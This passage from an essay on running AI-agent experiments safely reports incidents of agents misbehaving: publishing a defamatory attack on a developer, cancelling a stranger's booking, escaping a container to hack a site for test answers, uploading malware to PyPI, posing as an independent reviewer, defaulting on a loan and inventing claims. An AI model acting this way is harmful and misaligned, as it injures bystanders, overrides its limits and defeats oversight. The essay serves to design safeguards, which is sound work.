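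The agent then researched him and published a post of about 1,100 words attacking him. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had decided AI agents "aren't welcome contributors". The agent later published an apology but left the attack online.

About a week after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh quotes the operator, who called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on OpenClaw and was told to find bugs, fix them and blog about its work. When it reported a comment, the operator usually told it to reply without asking first. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and said their only reaction to the complaints was to tell the agent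 to "act more professional". The operator kept it running for six more days. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator's apology applied only if the experiment had personally harmed Shambaugh.

The agent's personality file contained a description of it as a "scientific programming God" and an instruction not to stand down if it was right, but none of the tricks people normally use to get around a model's safeguards. The agent could edit the file, and the operator didn't know when the instruction not to stand down had been added or changed.

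Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. His reasoning is careful, but the operator is anonymous and hasn't released full logs, so the experiment provided only weak evidence about what agents do by themselves, even though it harmed a bystander.

The harm also spread beyond the agent's original post, in ways that deleting the post would not have undone. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotes that an AI had made up and attributed to him, and later withdrew the article.

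### When human-subjects rules apply

In the United States, the main rules for research on people are federal regulations called the Common Rule. They cover research that federal agencies conduct or fund, and some universities apply them more widely. A company, charity or individual paying for their own experiment usually doesn't have to get approval from a review board.

Even where the rules apply, a bystander may not count as a research subject. A subject is a living person a researcher obtains information about, by interacting with them or by using identifiable private records. The 39 people who answered the agents' survey fit this definition. Pike probably doesn't, because AI Digest was studying the agent that wrote to him. If the staff had collected replies to study how people react to such emails, the recipients could have become subjects. People who never had a chance to refuse may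 therefore get the least protection from the rules.

Some bystanders never find out what happened. Willison quotes an OpenClaw agent that was trying to book a gym class in Australia. It found that the website let it cancel other people's reservations, tested this by cancelling the place of the person at the top of the waiting list, and told its user that the user had moved up from fourth place to third.

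A review board can waive consent if a study poses minimal risk and could not practicably be done otherwise. A board might accept a few polite, truthful emails, but it can't call the risk minimal if the agents may write anything to anyone. It could instead approve limits on what leaves the experiment, such as what kinds of people the agents may contact, how many messages they may send and who checks the messages. The board would then not have to predict what the agents will attempt, and staff would have to return to it before allowing anything outside the limits.

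Researchers also share an interest in honesty. Collins (2026) explains in *The AI behind the curtain* that experimental economists don't deceive their subjects, partly because people who suspect deception behave differently and spoil the experiment. No law requires this, but economists who break the norm struggle to get published. Agents that send false claims could do similar damage by making charities and officials suspicious of honest researchers.

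### Who is responsible for an agent's acts

The law is moving toward holding the people who deploy AI responsible for what it does. In June 2026, Willison quoted an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders about a German ruling that held Google liable for errors in its AI-written search summaries. Schneier and Sanders argue that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, because companies could otherwise escape liability by replacing people with AI. The ruling concerned text on Google's own site, so it applies only by analogy to an agent that emails strangers or posts on other sites.

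California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The injured person still has to prove the rest of the case. Experimenters therefore can't use "we didn't tell it to do that" as a legal defense, even when the uninstructed behavior is their finding.

These rules don't help if nobody can identify the experimenter. Shambaugh had no one to complain to for days, and the operator had switched between models from several developers so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Every experiment should have a named organization responsible for it and one person in charge of contact with outsiders.

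### Approving messages before they leave

The Village now tells its agents to submit the recipient and content for approval before messaging a stranger. Binksmith says staff approve a message only if it should provide substantial value to the recipient. Staff introduced this test because agents often overestimated the value of their messages or didn't consider it. A genuine booking request to a venue would probably pass, but the note to Pike would fail. Reviewers also need to check a message's facts, since the false claims about Heifer made the benefits tool look more valuable than it was.

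If a person must approve each outgoing message, a rejected message still stays in the logs, so researchers can prevent the harm and preserve the finding. But an agent that knows a person will read its drafts may write more honestly. Researchers could instead have the mail server hold every outgoing message for a day for review, without telling the agent anything false about delivery. They should expect late replies to cause some confusion.

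Blocking every message would also prevent replies, and the false Heifer endorsement began with a reply. To find surprising behavior, it is probably best to let a few truthful, useful messages through and hold the rest.

The Village's system also has gaps. Agents don't need approval to contact other AI agents, but people run the websites where those agents meet, and one Claude agent wrote nearly all the comments on a small blogging platform. The system relies on agents following instructions, so if they comply 99% of the time, 20 out of 2,000 messages still go out without review. Willison first thought the staff should have cut off the agents' email accounts, but then realized that an agent with a browser could open a free account elsewhere. Researchers therefore need both an instruction and a technical block on the obvious routes.

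Reviewing messages takes time. Four agents attempted about 300 emails in two weeks. At the same rate, 27 agents would produce about 2,000 requests, which would take about 67 hours to review at two minutes each. A daily limit on requests would reduce the load, but the software should still record any attempts above the limit.

### Limits on money, machines and running time

A spending limit protects the experimenter's budget better than it protects outsiders. For example, it doesn't stop an agent from taking on debts. In *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, floomf2653 mentions that Claude Opus 4.6, a Village agent, decided not to repay a loan it had received on a prediction market website. Researchers should also ban borrowing and require approval for contracts. They would miss little surprising behavior by doing so, because they can still see what the agent tried to sign.

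MJ Rathbun ran on an isolated virtual machine, which protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. Isolation can also fail. Willison describes how an OpenAI model broke out of its container in July 2026 and hacked into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs of its own security tests and found six in which Claude had reached real organizations' systems. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner meant that it did. In one incident, Claude uploaded malware to PyPI, a public collection of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour. Claude had first tried to get money for a phone number so that it could open an account. When that failed, it found a free email provider instead.

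AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in the tests where they acted against real people. One agent opened two GitHub accounts to push malicious code into a stranger's project, using the second to pose as an independent reviewer. These were hacking tests, and AISI had switched off some of the models' safeguards, so they provide little evidence of how often a shopkeeping agent would do such things. They show that staff should try to reach the internet from inside the sandbox before a run and not rely on what the prompt says. Sealing the environment completely reduces the yield of surprising behavior the most, because it removes the outsiders whose requests and rules create unplanned events.

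Daily checks missed the invented phone number in the App Store trial and would have been far too slow to stop the email to Pike. The most useful automated monitor checks each message, purchase or post just before the agent completes it. If the monitor holds only that action and lets the agent carry on, the experiment can still find almost as much surprising behavior.

Researchers should write stopping rules before the run, when they aren't yet curious about how a strange episode will end. Shambaugh suspects that MJ Rathbun's operator was too interested in the experiment to stop it. A sensible rule would be to pause all outside contact after the first credible complaint until someone has read the agents' recent messages. The agents could keep working among themselves, so a long run would not lose its history.

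### Telling people and making amends

Every message from an agent should say that it comes from an AI, name the organization responsible and give a contact address that a person reads. The email to Pike told him he was dealing with an AI system and linked to the Village, which helped Willison trace it. If a recipient asks for the messages to stop, every agent in the experiment should stop contacting them. Disclosure reduces realism, because people may ignore an AI or answer it differently. But without disclosure, researchers would be studying how people respond to a deception they never agreed to.

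Compensation can cover a supplier's extra work or a participant's time, but it can't repair a damaged reputation. Researchers should set money aside before the run and have staff make any offers, since the Village's agents promised payments they couldn't make. Paying people afterwards doesn't affect how much surprising behavior the experiment finds, but advertising payment in advance would attract people who want the money.

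Warning a company before a trial can make the test less realistic. Kapoor and colleagues told Apple's product security team their results four weeks before publishing them, so that Apple could prepare for floods of apps submitted by agents. They also stopped their dry runs before submission to avoid adding to Apple's review queue. The notice protected Apple from people who might copy the experiment, but not from the experiment itself. If Apple's reviewers had known which app to expect, they might have treated it differently. One compromise is to tell a company's security or legal team in advance and ask it not to tell the staff who will deal with the agent.

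### Opening access in stages

Before a run, researchers should rank the possible harms by how easily someone could undo them. A supplier can cancel a wrong order if the agent corrects it in time. A stranger can't recover the two minutes spent on a pointless email, but the loss is small. A false claim to a charity can spread before anyone corrects it. A published attack on a named person, or malware on someone else's computer, may be impossible to undo. Staff should keep approving by hand any action that could cause harm this lasting, however well the agents have behaved.

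For other actions, they can widen access step by step:

| Stage | What the agents can reach | What staff check before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Simulated inboxes, shops and websites | What the agents tried to send, buy or publish |
| Read-only | The real web, with no way to post or send | How much traffic they caused, and any attempts to get around the block |
| Volunteers | People and firms that have agreed to take part | False claims, broken promises and responses to refusals |
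| Approved contact | Strangers, with a person checking each action | Complaints, and how many requests staff had to refuse |
| Limited freedom | Routine actions that someone can easily cancel, up to a fixed number | Whether the limits still hold after each new model or goal |

Even read-only access can burden others. According to Willison, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, found hundreds of thousands of data queries from OpenAI's agents.

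A few good messages aren't enough reason for staff to widen access. The Village's agents were mostly truthful in their first puzzle emails but started making things up after five to ten of them. If staff read 300 attempted messages and find no serious falsehoods, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 1% on the rate of serious falsehoods per message, so another 200 messages could still contain two on average. The true risk may be higher, because one false note in an agent's memory can affect every email that follows.
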